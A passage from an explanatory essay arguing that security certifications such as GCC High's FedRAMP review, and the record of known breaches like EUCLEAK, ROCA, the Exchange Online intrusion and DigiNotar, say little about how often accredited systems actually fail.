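Microsoft called the reporting flawed and said that GCC High had passed an exhaustive technical review by agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP's own office, and that it undergoes an annual audit. Both accounts could be right, because reviewers can complete every required step and still not learn enough to be confident. Even if nobody ever reports a breach of GCC High, that won't settle the argument, because the system may be secure or the attackers may have gone unnoticed.

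### What known breaches can prove

Five failures give a failure rate only if we know how many comparable systems assessors approved. Five is 10% of 50 systems but 0.1% of 5,000. Nobody knows the right total, because an organisation has little reason to announce that an attacker tried to get in and failed, and often wouldn't know about the attempt. There is also no comparison group, so similar systems that nobody had assessed might have fallen sooner or more often.

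Even successful attacks become public partly by luck. A Gmail user noticed the false Google certificate because Google's Chrome browser made an extra check on Google's own sites. The State Department discovered the Exchange Online intrusion through an alert its own staff had written, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. EUCLEAK might still be unknown if Roche had not returned to a project he had abandoned. MITRE had gone 15 years without a major incident before 2024, but that is weak evidence of strong defences, since some intruders may have gone unnoticed.

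The known cases probably also misrepresent how common each cause is. An attacker who exceeds the assumed class is likely to be good at hiding, so the breach may go undetected or unexplained. Weak passwords and forgotten keys are much easier to find afterwards. An investigator who finds a careless mistake may also blame it too much, even if the attacker could have succeeded without it. The lack of a proven case in which the attacker exceeded the assumed class is therefore poor evidence that such cases are rare.

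A single case can still refute a general claim. EUCLEAK shows that dozens of evaluations can miss a serious flaw in a chip, and ROCA shows that a certified product can generate weak keys. The Exchange Online intrusion shows that a service can satisfy government requirements while its owner neglects a key that opens almost any mailbox. DigiNotar's accreditation and secured server room were not good evidence that an intruder could not reach its servers over the network.
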